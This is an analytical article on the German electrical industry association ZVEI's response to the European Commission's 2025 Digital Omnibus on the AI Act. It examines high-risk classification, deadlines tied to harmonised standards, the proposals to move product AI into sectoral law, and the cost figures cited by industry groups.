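# ZVEI's reaction to the European Commission's Digital Omnibus on AI

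## ZVEI, the AI Act and the Commission's proposal

ZVEI is the German association of the electrical and digital industry. It supported the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Commission's proposal of 19 November 2025 to amend the EU's AI Act, but wanted lawmakers to go further. *Industrial AI in the AI Omnibus* (2026), which ZVEI published on 5 May while the EU institutions were still negotiating, called the omnibus "a crucial step" and asked for a robust mechanism against overlapping obligations. ZVEI preferred to have the safety requirements for products with AI written into the laws on those products.

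The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since 1 August 2024, though most of its duties start later. The Act matters to ZVEI because its members make sensors, chips, automation equipment, radio equipment and medical devices. ZVEI's chief executive, Wolfgang Weber, put the membership at more than 1,100 companies and the industry's yearly research spending at €22 billion in *From engineering excellence to smart manufacturing* (Weber, 2026). In the article, dated 12 January, he repeated the association's demand to exempt "Industrial AI" from the Act. ZVEI uses the term for AI in industrial settings, such as software that predicts machine failures or checks product quality. Weber did not mention the omnibus, which was then less than two months old.

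Many of the members' products had to meet EU safety law long before the AI Act. The EU regulates them through the New Legislative Framework (NLF), a common model for product safety laws. Each sectoral law covers one kind of product and states in general terms what it must achieve, while technical standards supply the detail. Before selling a product, the manufacturer must complete a conformity assessment to check that it meets the law. Manufacturers may assess some products themselves, while others need an outside body. The manufacturer then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. In its German position paper *Potenzial Industrieller KI entfesseln, Doppelregulierung abbauen* (July 2025), ZVEI argued that industrial AI differs from AI in fields that had no rules before, because the NLF laws and the new Product Liability Directive already cover it.

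ZVEI's *Verschlankung des AI Acts* (2025), a June paper on slimming down the Act, includes a survey in which 65% of member companies did not yet know how they would implement the law and 85% said that it did not make them more competitive. Only 30% agreed that it increased legal certainty. ZVEI did not give the number of respondents, and a lobby's poll of its own members is weak evidence of a law's effects on companies. In the same paper, companies in the industry reported that their biggest obstacles to AI were unclear economic benefits, missing data or fear of data misuse, and a shortage of skilled staff, which is less convenient for ZVEI's argument.

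### How a product becomes "high-risk"

Apart from outright bans, the AI Act's strictest requirements apply to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of how it is used or because of the product it is part of.

Annex III lists the high-risk uses, among them recruitment, education and law enforcement. Software for ranking job applicants is high-risk because of what it does, whatever device it runs on. Systems that perform only a narrow procedural task or otherwise pose no significant risk are exempt from the high-risk category, but the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) has to document its assessment and, under the 2024 text, register the system.

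Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself. Second, that law must require a third party to assess the product before sale. Annex III can also affect ZVEI's members, since it includes safety components in the supply of electricity, but the association's main complaint was about Article 6(1) and Annex I.

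Annex I has two parts, and much of the later dispute turns on the difference between them.

Section A lists NLF laws, including those on machinery, radio equipment, medical devices, toys and lifts. If a product under one of these laws contains a high-risk AI system, the AI Act's requirements apply directly to that system, in addition to those of the sectoral law.

Section B contains the laws on cars, tractors, aircraft, trains and ships' equipment, among others. Under Article 2(2), nearly all of the AI Act does not apply to these products. The exceptions are the classification rule in Article 6(1), a review clause, and a group of articles that amend the sectoral laws themselves. Those amendments oblige the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it next writes detailed rules for, say, vehicles. Once that has happened, the article on regulatory sandboxes (supervised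 test environments for new AI) also applies. A carmaker therefore meets the AI requirements through vehicle law, and only after the EU has updated it. Until then, Section B works much like an exemption. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a European technology industry association, likewise wrote that AI Act requirements reach these products once lawmakers have built them into the sectoral law.

### An industrial robot under the 2024 law

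A robot arm in a factory might work beside people. A camera monitors the space around it, and a machine-learning model detects when a person comes too close and stops the arm.

The maker starts with the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. The maker must assess the robot's risks, design against them and compile technical documentation. For most machines, it could then carry out the conformity assessment itself. But a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must assess machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensure a safety function. It is debatable whether that phrase covers a model that stops learning before it leaves the factory, but this example assumes that it covers the robot's model.

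Then comes the AI Act as the EU adopted it in 2024. The detection software performs a safety function, machinery law stands in Section A, and a notified body has to assess the software. That satisfies Article 6(1), so the software is a high-risk AI system. The maker now has to:

- run a risk management process over the system's whole life;
- train and test the model on relevant and sufficiently representative data;
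- keep technical documentation and build in automatic logging;
- give the factory usable instructions and make human oversight possible;
- reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

It also needs a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the software after sale. Under the 2024 text, these requirements would have applied to the robot from 2 August 2027. A similar robot that stops at a conventional light barrier, without AI, would be subject only to the Machinery Regulation and any other applicable product laws.

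In *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026), a set of questions and answers from April, ZVEI wrote that manufacturers must carry out two separate conformity assessments for one product. This overstates what the law requires. Under Article 43(3), the robot's maker follows the machinery procedure, and the AI requirements become part of it. Article 8(2) lets the maker combine the paperwork and testing. ZVEI made a sounder complaint about double regulation later in the same document, where it acknowledged both articles but argued that they merge procedures without removing overlapping requirements, and that many notified bodies do not yet have approval to check compliance with the AI Act.

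The robot also illustrates a problem with definitions that ZVEI raised in June 2025. In the Machinery Regulation, "safety component" covers only parts sold separately. In the AI Act, it covers any component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The robot's built-in detection software is therefore a safety component only under the AI Act. This mismatch changes little for the detection software, because the Machinery Regulation covers built-in systems under another heading. It matters more for software such as a model that plans the arm's path, which has no safety function but may cause the arm to hit someone if it fails. A maker could spend a lot of time working out whether the AI Act's definition includes such a model. ZVEI reported that many companies did not know whether their products were high-risk.

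### What a standard does for the maker

The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy but does not specify how accurate a robot that must recognise a person has to be. Harmonised standards are meant to fill such gaps. The Commission asks the European standards organisations to write a standard, engineers from industry and elsewhere draft it in committees, and the Commission cites the finished text in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a maker that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why.

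Using a standard is voluntary, but a maker that does not use one has to work out for itself what the law requires and defend the result. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised makers of industrial AI to base their risk assessments on current technical standards until harmonised ones appear, and to consider the state of science and technology as well if they want to avoid liability.

For some products a standard also decides whether the maker needs a notified body. Suppose that a ZVEI member sells a scanner that detects people near a machine, and that its model does not evolve. The Machinery Regulation lets the maker of such a device assess it alone, provided it has applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant machinery requirements. Article 43(3) of the AI Act adds a condition. The maker of a high-risk system may use this option only if it has also applied harmonised standards,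 or substitute specifications from the Commission, for all the AI Act's requirements on such systems. While those do not exist, the maker has to go to a notified body. (One can dispute whether the scanner is high-risk in the first place, since Article 6(1) speaks of products that must undergo third-party assessment and this maker can avoid it. Article 43(3) seems to presuppose that at least some such products are.)

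This is why ZVEI repeatedly warns that missing standards force companies into third-party checks. The warning is true of the scanner but not of the robot arm, whose self-evolving safety software needs assessment by a notified body under machinery law with or without standards. A standard would only make that assessment more predictable.

### The proposal of 19 November 2025

The European Commission's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2025), the German version of the proposal, lists among its reasons the still-missing standards for high-risk systems and delays in designating national authorities and conformity assessment bodies. The stated aim was for the AI Act to take effect on time, smoothly and proportionately. The Commission estimated savings of €297 million to €433 million. It did not carry out an impact assessment because, it said, the changes were technical and left no policy options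 worth comparing.

The proposal, COM(2025) 836, was one of several that the Commission presented that day. A separate "Digital Omnibus" deals with data law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the reporting of cybersecurity incidents. Frankfurt School's *Anhang zum Positionspapier* (2026), a commentary on the package, also lists a regulation on European Business Wallets. The similar names make it easy to confuse ZVEI's views on the different proposals. Before November 2025, ZVEI used "Digital Omnibus" for the whole package. *Europe should not rush weak solutions and miss out on real simplification* (2026), a letter that ZVEI signed with 29 other associations on 11 June 2026, criticises "half measures" in the omnibus on data and cybersecurity and does not assess the AI proposal.

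The Commission's main changes to the AI Act were these:

- The high-risk rules would apply later than 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, with the timing linked to the availability of standards or other support.
- The Commission and the member states would promote AI literacy, in place of a general duty on companies to ensure it among their staff. Training duties for those who deploy high-risk systems would remain.
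- Small mid-cap companies, which have outgrown the definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise but have fewer than 750 employees, would get some of the relief that smaller firms already had, such as simpler technical documentation.
- Providers would have less registration work for systems in an Annex III field that they had judged not to be high-risk.
- Providers and deployers of any AI system could process sensitive personal data, with safeguards, to find and correct bias.
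- The AI Office, the Commission's own supervisory unit for AI, would oversee many systems built on general-purpose AI models, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines.
- An organisation that wanted to become a notified body under both the AI Act and a product law in Section A could submit one application and undergo one assessment.

The proposal did not move any product law from Section A of Annex I to Section B. The European Commission stated in its explanatory memorandum that the amendments change neither which AI systems the Act regulates nor the substantive requirements for them. It promised guidelines on the overlap with machinery law. The robot maker would have gained time and perhaps a wider choice of notified bodies, but would still have had to meet both the Act and machinery law.

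In *Cut and simplify* (2025), its June position paper for the omnibus, ZVEI had instead called on the EU to exempt the products in Section A from the AI Act or, alternatively, to merge Section A into Section B. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) notes that in December 2025 the Commission proposed, in a separate health package, to move medical devices, including those for in vitro diagnostics, from Section A to Section B. That package did not do the same for machinery or radio equipment.

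## Later deadlines tied to technical standards, and the smaller changes

The Commission left Annex I unchanged but proposed postponing the high-risk rules, a delay ZVEI had wanted since June 2025. *Cut and simplify*, dated 19 June, lists ZVEI's requests for an omnibus that the Commission had announced but not yet written. Most of the paper concerns cybersecurity and data law. Its one page on AI contains four requests: regulate industrial AI through sectoral law, keep the duties for large language models with the companies that develop them, tie the AI Act's deadlines to harmonised standards, and do without a separate directive on AI liability.

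ZVEI wanted the deadlines to fall 24 months after the standards were published. It repeated the figure on 10 October 2025 in *Nationale Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung*, a comment on Germany's draft law for carrying out the Act, but there it counted the 24 months from the standards' "availability". Neither version specifies whether the period begins when the standards organisations publish a standard or when the Commission later cites it in the Official Journal. For the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the cybersecurity of digital products, ZVEI specified the Official Journal.

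### ZVEI's reasons for waiting

ZVEI noted in its German paper of 19 June that the first standards were originally due by the end of 2024. That would have given companies about 19 months to apply them before the Annex III rules started, and 31 months before the Annex I rules. By June 2025, ZVEI estimated the delay at roughly two years, which meant the standards would arrive after the Annex III rules started and about seven months before the Annex I rules.

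Like companies, market surveillance authorities and notified bodies need the standards and time to prepare. In October ZVEI added that the German draft law set no binding timetable for the designations on which product approvals depend. It pointed to the slow start of the EU's Medical Devices Regulation and predicted a considerable bottleneck for new products with AI.

The bottleneck would arise because makers of products like the scanner described earlier would all need a notified body at once while the standards were missing. If lawmakers would not postpone the deadlines, ZVEI wanted them to at least let manufacturers assess their own products until the standards existed.

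ZVEI also cited a Commission study on costs, though inconsistently. In June it wrote that the conformity assessment of one AI product could cost more than €300,000, but in October that complying with the Act could cost up to €300,000 per high-risk system.

The 24-month figure is the least well supported. ZVEI called it "realistic" and referred to an older position paper on transition periods, but did not show how it arrived at the number. It asked for 36 months for the Cyber Resilience Act. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) wrote in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, its position paper of 23 February 2026, that companies would depend on up to 35 harmonised standards and typically need at least 12 months to implement even one. If that is right, six months is too short, but 24 is not necessarily correct, because a company can work on several standards in parallel.

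### Why the standards were late

The Commission ordered the standards from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations whose joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes them. ZVEI blamed the delay on a deadline that had been too tight from the start. *Position Paper on the Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, instead attributes the delay to the complexity of reaching consensus on such standards, which made the key ones unlikely to be final before December 2026.

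In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) changed their procedure, announcing an "exceptional package of measures" to have the key standards available by the last quarter of 2026. The measures included asking JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts already working on the standards to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The committee met in Copenhagen from 18 to 21 November, the same week as the Commission's proposal. According to CEN and CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, the Commission stressed at the meeting that it urgently needed the "long-overdue" standards, which were at varying stages of maturity.

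After CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission reviews whether it accurately reflects the Act before citing it in the Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The first AI Act standard to be cited was EN 18286:2026, on quality management. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). That was almost two years after the original date for the first standards.

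EN 18286 helps a manufacturer organise its quality management, but it does not specify how reliably a robot's camera must detect a person. It also does not exempt the scanner's maker from assessment by the notified body. For that exemption, the maker needs standards on all the technical requirements in Section 2 of the Act's high-risk chapter, and quality management belongs to Section 3. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that work on AI standards was still going on at the end of November 2026, when Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who examines complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about it.

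### How the Commission's mechanism would have worked

The Commission also tied the start of the high-risk rules to outside support, but more loosely than ZVEI had asked. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the English text of the proposal, contains this sequence:

1. The Commission adopts a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" with the high-risk chapter are available.
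2. The high-risk rules apply to Annex III systems 6 months after the decision, and to AI in Annex I products 12 months after it.
3. If the Commission takes no decision, or takes it too late to produce an earlier date, the rules start anyway on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

These last dates are later than the original dates by 16 months for Annex III and 12 months for Annex I. The Commission could bring the Annex III date forward only by taking a decision before 2 June 2027, and the Annex I date only by taking one before 2 August 2027.

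The word "measures" gave the Commission wide discretion. Under recital 22, these measures "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications (substitute requirements that the Commission adopts) and Commission guidelines. The proposed article does not define "adequate", so the Commission could arguably have triggered the deadlines with guidelines alone. Guidelines would not have let the scanner's maker assess its product itself, so its duties could have started while it still had to wait for a notified body, which ZVEI wanted to prevent.

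If all the standards instead appear on 1 March 2027 and the Commission takes its decision the same day, the robot maker's duties under Annex I start on 1 March 2028, or on 1 March 2029 under ZVEI's rule. The table adds two less favourable cases.

| Standards published and decision taken | Proposal: Annex III | Proposal: Annex I | ZVEI's rule: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 | 1 March 2029 |
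| 1 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 1 December 2029 |
| Never | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 | No start date |

In the second case, companies with Annex III systems would have had the standards for one day before the rules applied. The third case shows the weakness of ZVEI's request, which contained no final deadline. Companies send experts to the committees that write the standards, so the regulated industry could have postponed the law by drafting slowly. Nothing suggests that anyone planned this, but the possibility is a good reason for a legislator to insist on a final deadline.

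The last dates also made ZVEI's 24 months almost impossible from the outset. To give companies 24 months before 2 August 2028, the standards had to be available by 2 August 2026. For Annex III, they had to be available by 2 December 2025, less than two weeks after the Commission presented its proposal. CEN and CENELEC were then aiming for the last quarter of 2026. Even EN 18286 missed the August date. Its citation was announced on 19 October 2026, so the 24 months end on 19 October 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year in which the Act, as amended in 2026, takes full effect.

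The 2024 Act already exempted high-risk systems placed on the market before the rules start, unless their design changes significantly. In recital 21 of the proposal, the European Commission clarified that this exemption covers a whole type and model, which eases the deadline for companies that build in series. If the robot maker lawfully sells one unit before the start date, it can go on selling identical robots afterwards without meeting the new requirements. BDI wanted this clarification moved into the article itself, where it would have more legal weight.

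### Objections from industry and from occupational safety

BDI disliked the mechanism and asked for a fixed date. A company planning a product in early 2026 could not know whether the Annex I rules would start to apply in 2027 or in August 2028, because the Commission alone would decide. BDI wanted to postpone all the high-risk rules by 24 months, to 2 August 2028 for Annex III and 2 August 2029 for Annex I, and to suspend fines for the same period. It also doubted that lawmakers could pass the whole omnibus before August 2026, so it urged them to adopt the new dates first, as a separate measure.

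This objection also applies to ZVEI's request, since the end of a committee's work is no easier to predict than a Commission decision. BDI had itself asked for a link to standards in an earlier paper, *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, along with an extension of at least 24 months. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Under ZVEI's rule, a company would not know the date in advance, but it would always have two years' notice, compared with the 6 or 12 months the Commission offered. With a fixed date, companies know when the rules start, but the standards may not exist by then, which was the problem with the fixed dates in the 2024 Act.

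KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, thought the delay went too far. KAN brings together employers, employees, the federal and state governments and the statutory accident insurers. In its March 2026 position, it accepted that unfinished standards could justify postponing Section 2 of the high-risk chapter, which contains the technical requirements. It saw no such justification for postponing Section 1, which determines which systems count as high-risk, or Section 3, which sets out the duties of providers and of the organisations that use the systems. Section 3, for example, requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace, which they can do without a technical standard.

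KAN's distinction is sound for duties of this kind, but not for all of Section 3. That section includes quality management, for which the Commission did order a standard. Many of a provider's other duties in Section 3 are to ensure that a system meets Section 2, so they would require little while Section 2 was on hold.

KAN also wanted the same start date for Annex I and Annex III. It argued that makers of products already regulated by EU law had known about the Act since 2024 and did not need such a long transition. ZVEI, by contrast, treated existing product law as a reason to take these products out of the Act. KAN's case against a long delay also relied on its expectation that many standards would be ready by the end of 2026, which now looks optimistic with the first citation coming only in October.

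### ZVEI's verdict and the smaller changes

On 13 November 2025, six days before the proposal, ZVEI and its French counterpart FIEEC (2025) were still calling on the EU to avoid double regulation of industrial AI. ZVEI (2026) commented on the omnibus on 6 February 2026, in a paper on the Digital Fitness Check, the Commission's wider review of EU digital law. It wrote that it had expected the omnibus to resolve many problems with the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Data Act, but that discussions at the time offered "little assurance" of the necessary corrections. It called the Fitness Check a final opportunity to make them.

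This judgement covers three laws and the state of the negotiations, not the AI deadlines specifically. It is consistent with ZVEI later supporting the omnibus on AI while making further demands. A comparison with ZVEI's two papers of 19 June 2025 shows why the association was not satisfied.

| ZVEI's requests on AI, June 2025 | The Commission's proposal, November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Exempt the products in Annex I, Section A, or merge Section A into Section B | No change |
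| Start the rules 24 months after publication of the standards | Start 6 or 12 months after a Commission decision, with fixed last dates |
| Failing that, allow self-assessment until standards exist | Not included |
| Keep the duties for a general-purpose AI model with its original developer when another company adapts it | Definition of "provider" unchanged; guidelines promised on responsibilities along the value chain |
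| Use existing market surveillance authorities | Sectoral authorities keep supervising AI in Annex I products |
| No AI Liability Directive | Not part of the proposal; the Commission had already decided to withdraw the draft directive |

ZVEI's request about general-purpose models concerned companies that fine-tune a large language model for their own products, meaning they train it further on their own data. ZVEI feared that such a company could become the model's "provider" and have to meet obligations that require inside knowledge of how the original developer built it. ZVEI wanted the Commission to interpret the existing rules differently, so the absence of an amendment does not in itself mean that the Commission refused. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 had already narrowed the problem. As a rule of thumb, a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification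 takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Some of the smaller changes relate to points that ZVEI raised in October 2025. It wanted regulatory sandboxes where companies could complete a legally binding conformity assessment, and it wanted applications answered within 30 days. The European Commission instead proposed an EU-level sandbox only for systems under the AI Office's supervision, which leaves out AI in machinery and other Annex I products. A proposed change to Article 60 was more useful to ZVEI's members. It would let makers of Section A products test high-risk AI in real conditions before sale. The robot maker could test its detection software in a customer's factory, following a test plan.

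ZVEI had also asked how the authorities would define the "types" of AI system that a notified body may assess. The Commission answered with a list of codes. To assess the robot's camera software, a notified body would probably need one code for machinery law and another for AI that processes images and video. BDI rejected the codes as too detailed and their boundaries as unclear. It also pointed out that the promised single application for notified bodies would be available only where the sectoral law already provides for such a procedure.

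ZVEI had not asked in June or October for the changes on AI literacy, small mid-cap companies or registration. BDI welcomed the relief for mid-caps and the end of registration for systems judged not to be high-risk. KAN opposed both. It considered mid-caps, which may have up to €150 million in turnover, large enough to meet the full documentation and quality management rules. It argued that without the register, an employer would have to ask the provider how it had classified the software. KAN wanted to keep the register and also require providers to tell users, ideally in the instructions, that a system does not count as high-risk.

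## The demand to move product AI into sectoral law

Later deadlines would have given ZVEI's members more time to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, but ZVEI's bigger demand was that the Act not apply directly to their products.

### From exemption to merger

ZVEI's papers of 19 June 2025 set out two options for the products in Section A of Annex I to the AI Act. ZVEI preferred to exempt them from the Act. Lawmakers would then add AI rules to the product laws only where such rules were necessary and still missing, and would not go beyond the Act. The alternative was to merge Section A into Section B, so that the products would "fall under the exemptions of Article 2 (2)". ZVEI argued that the Act did little for health and safety because product law already guaranteed both, with or without AI.

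On 21 July 2025 ZVEI asked for the exemption again, without mentioning the merger. *Strengthening digital sovereignty*, ZVEI and FIEEC's joint paper of 13 November 2025, has the broadest wording: "Industrial applications should be exempt from the AI Act". Taken literally, this could exempt AI outside Section A, such as the safety components for electricity supply in Annex III. Elsewhere in the paper, the two associations asked only to avoid double regulation under the AI Act and laws such as the Machinery Regulation, so the broad sentence may just be loosely worded.

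By April 2026, moving product AI into sectoral law had become ZVEI's main demand. The European Parliament had adopted it in March, and on 30 April ZVEI published questions and answers defending it. ZVEI now described the goal as a single conformity assessment with the same level of protection. It denied that any sector would escape the high-risk rules, arguing that the classification and the "relevant" duties would remain and only move into product law.

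ZVEI consistently wanted AI rules for products to be in product law and no stricter than the AI Act. But in June 2025 it wanted AI requirements only where they were necessary, while in April 2026 it promised that the existing requirements would stay. If lawmakers decided that lifts need no rules on training data, the result would meet the 2025 demand but contradict the 2026 promise.

### How the merger would work

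As with cars and aircraft, only the classification rule in Article 6(1) and a few other articles of the AI Act would still apply to products moved to Section B. The technical requirements in Section 2 of the high-risk chapter, the duties in Section 3 and the Act's rules on conformity assessment would no longer apply directly.

The wording that lawmakers add to each product law will determine whether these rules return. For aviation, the Commission only has to take the Section 2 requirements "into account" when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components, and it has no deadline for adopting those detailed rules.

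Parliament chose a stronger wording for at least some of the laws in Section A. A negotiating document of 8 May 2026 sets its amendments beside the European Commission's proposal. Parliament's clause on in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood) contains three rules:

1. The "relevant" requirements of Section 2 count as essential requirements of the diagnostics regulation.
2. The Commission may amend that regulation's own safety requirements by delegated act, for example to deal with new technologies.
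3. When the Commission writes detailed rules for devices with high-risk AI, it must take Section 2 into account and must not go beyond the AI Act.

The Commission writes a delegated act itself, after consulting national experts. Parliament and the member states can block it within a set period but cannot amend it. This is usually faster than passing a new law, which requires both to agree on a text. Even the omnibus, which lawmakers rushed because of the August 2026 deadline, took almost eight months.

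The first rule in the list matters most because it does not depend on a delegated act. If the clause on machinery worked the same way, the maker of the robot arm would have to meet the AI Act's requirements on data, logging and accuracy as part of machinery law, presumably from the day Article 6(1) applied. Delegated acts would only adapt those requirements. The clause does not specify which requirements are "relevant" and does not mention Section 3.

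| | Section A, 2024 law | Section B, aviation | Parliament's clause on diagnostics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical requirements (Section 2) | Apply directly | Apply once the Commission writes them into aviation rules | Count as requirements of the product law |
| Duties of providers and deployers (Section 3) | Apply directly | Do not apply directly | Not carried over; only the product law's own duties apply |
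| Outside assessment, where required | Notified body that also meets the AI Act's criteria | Aviation authorities | Notified body under the diagnostics regulation |

The gap in the second row is larger for some products than for others. Medical device law already requires manufacturers to have a quality management system, while machinery law does not require one from every manufacturer and has few rules for the factory that uses the robot. Under Section 3, that factory has to inform its workers and assign competent people to oversee the system. Occupational safety law may cover some of this, but the merger alone would not preserve these duties.

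### ZVEI's case against two sets of rules

ZVEI's complaint about the two definitions of "safety component" proved well founded. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that resulted from the omnibus, acknowledges in recital 7 that the AI Act's definition was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk. Lawmakers narrowed the definition, which they could have done without moving any product law.

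ZVEI described similar uncertainty for other products in its German paper of June 2025. The Commission drafted guidance on radio equipment in July 2024 but had not finished it almost a year later. ZVEI wrote that the first draft would have unintentionally made many more systems high-risk. A draft Q&A on medical devices had about 40 entries but left some points open.

In April 2026, ZVEI named two conflicts for medical devices, which DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026), one of ZVEI's sources, explains in more detail. One concerns updates. When a manufacturer retrains a model that finds tumours in scans, the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment if the update is a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the manufacturer had not planned in the first assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Medical device law instead uses "significant change", and the two tests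 can give different results for the same update.

The other conflict is over how far manufacturers must reduce risk. DIGITALEUROPE contrasted the AI Act's duty to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" with medical device law, which allows a risk if the clinical benefit justifies it. It exaggerated in concluding that a manufacturer cannot do both. Article 9 of the AI Act also allows remaining risks if they are judged acceptable, and it lets manufacturers combine its risk management with their existing process under other EU law. They still have to work out what the Act adds to EN ISO 14971, their established risk management standard.

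The merger would help more with the conflict over substantial modifications than with the one over risk. The rule requiring a new assessment after a substantial modification would no longer apply, so the manufacturer would only have to follow medical device law. But the wording on risk is in Section 2, and Parliament's clause would import that wording into the diagnostics regulation. The Commission or the standards committees would still have to reconcile the two approaches.

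Some evidence supports ZVEI's complaint that too few notified bodies can carry out the combined procedure under Articles 8(2) and 43(3). DIGITALEUROPE cited an estimate by Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, that only about 20 of 44 such bodies planned to apply for designation under the Act. A manufacturer whose usual notified body is not among them has to find another or hire a second one. The merger would make the separate designation unnecessary, but it would not give the other bodies the AI expertise they would need if the requirements stayed the same.

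ZVEI also wrote that the merger would again allow self-assessment, which the lack of AI standards often prevents. Under Parliament's wording, this is doubtful for a product like the scanner. Even if the AI requirements became part of machinery law, its maker could avoid a notified body only if harmonised standards covered those requirements. DIGITALEUROPE was more careful and said the benefit depended on new standards for each sector that create a presumption of compliance.

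### Where the cost figures come from

In April 2026 ZVEI wrote that the Commission itself expected additional costs of up to €319,000 for a single high-risk product. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), which ZVEI signed in March, attributes the figure to the Commission's original impact assessment. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, DIGITALEUROPE's director general, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), rounded the figure to €320,000 and instead cited the 2021 study that the Commission had ordered to support the assessment.

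The think tank CEPS carried out that study with two partners. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) puts the cost of setting up an entirely new quality management system at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain it. Such a system probably accounts for most of the €319,000. CEPS stressed that a company bears the full cost only if it has no system yet, and that compliance costs less for its later products. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), the Commission's staff left this cost out of the impact assessment because most companies that make AI systems already have a quality management system. The figure that ZVEI presented as the Commission's estimate for each product is therefore more likely the worst case for a company's first product.

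ZVEI's lower figure, €23,850 to €40,400, applies if a company can reuse existing systems, for example for risk management. ZVEI attributed it to the Commission, linking to a Commission answer to a parliamentary question. This range is more relevant to ZVEI's members, many of whom already work under product law that requires such systems. ZVEI added that industrial AI usually sells in small numbers, and this does raise the cost per unit. Spread over 100 robots, €40,400 adds €404 to the cost of each, but over 10,000 it adds only about €4.

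ZVEI gave no source for its third figure, €30 billion over five years. It probably comes from Mueller (2021). *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* estimated that the Commission's 2021 draft would cost the whole European economy €31 billion over five years. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, and used numbers from the CEPS study. CEPS called the result grossly exaggerated. As far as it could reconstruct the calculation, Mueller had applied an extra cost of 17% to all investment in AI, although the study assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. The 17% also applied only to companies that did not yet meet any of the requirements. Correcting the first error alone reduces €31 billion to about €3.1 billion. Tech Monitor reported that the Commission also dismissed the estimate as "flawed" and that the Center stood by it.

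In 2026 DIGITALEUROPE presented the €31 billion figure as the cost of having two sets of rules for 2.2 million European manufacturers, which is not what Mueller had estimated. Despite its headline, Bonefeld-Dahl's article gives a lower DIGITALEUROPE estimate for complying with the AI Act, €3.3 billion a year or €16.5 billion over five years.

If the requirements stayed the same, the merger would save very little of the €319,000, provided that figure is mostly the cost of a quality management system. Companies that already have a system do not face this cost, and the others would avoid it only if the requirement to have one were dropped. Of the €23,850 to €40,400, the merger could save the part spent on duplicate paperwork and a second notified body, but ZVEI did not say how large that part is. The rest is spent on work such as checking data and testing accuracy, which the robot maker would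 still have to do. The €30 billion figure is almost no help in estimating the merger's savings, because it covers the whole economy and not just products in Section A.

Bonefeld-Dahl's best example also supports reducing the requirements, which ZVEI said it was not asking for. Animals kept triggering a manufacturer's safety light barriers at night and stopping production, so the company developed an AI camera that could tell them from people. It gave up after reviewing the AI Act's requirements, which included more documentation, evidence on bias and monitoring after sale. If sectoral law kept these requirements, the company would still face most of the same work.

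### TÜV AI.Lab's objections and ZVEI's replies

In March 2026, TÜV AI.Lab's *Analyse zu KI-Anforderungen in der EU-Gesetzgebung und Auswirkungen eines Sektor-Exits* argued against the merger. TÜV AI.Lab is a joint venture of five TÜV companies, which sell product testing and certification. DIGITALEUROPE pointed out that the certification industry would get more work without the merger. That is a reason to check the analysis carefully, but manufacturers also have a financial interest.

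TÜV AI.Lab found no AI-specific requirements in product law for 11 of the 12 product areas it examined. The exception was machinery law, which has rules for self-evolving systems and autonomous mobile machines, including keeping a system within defined limits and recording its safety-related decisions. These rules do not cover a stationary machine whose model no longer learns. The new Toy Safety Regulation contains no AI rules of its own, and its recitals refer to the AI Act for toys with AI.

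This weakens but does not refute ZVEI's June 2025 claim that product law already guarantees safety with or without AI. A law can require a lift to be safe without mentioning what controls it. TÜV AI.Lab acknowledged that such general rules cover AI but objected that they do not address risks such as poor training data.

ZVEI replied that the requirements would move into product law rather than disappear. DIGITALEUROPE added that TÜV AI.Lab had described the current product laws, not the laws after the merger. ZVEI's reply holds for the technical requirements in Section 2 if every product law gets a clause like the one on diagnostics. It does not hold for Section 3, and with the aviation wording it would be only a prediction. The European Parliament announced in its press release on the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), that obligations "can be less stringent" for products under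 sectoral laws, so it did not promise unchanged protection.

TÜV AI.Lab warned that lawmakers would have to write AI rules into 12 areas of product law and struggle to keep them consistent. ZVEI answered that supervision is already divided among many national authorities, while the Commission's AI Office deals mainly with general-purpose models. ZVEI is correct about supervision, but TÜV AI.Lab was mainly worried about the rules themselves.

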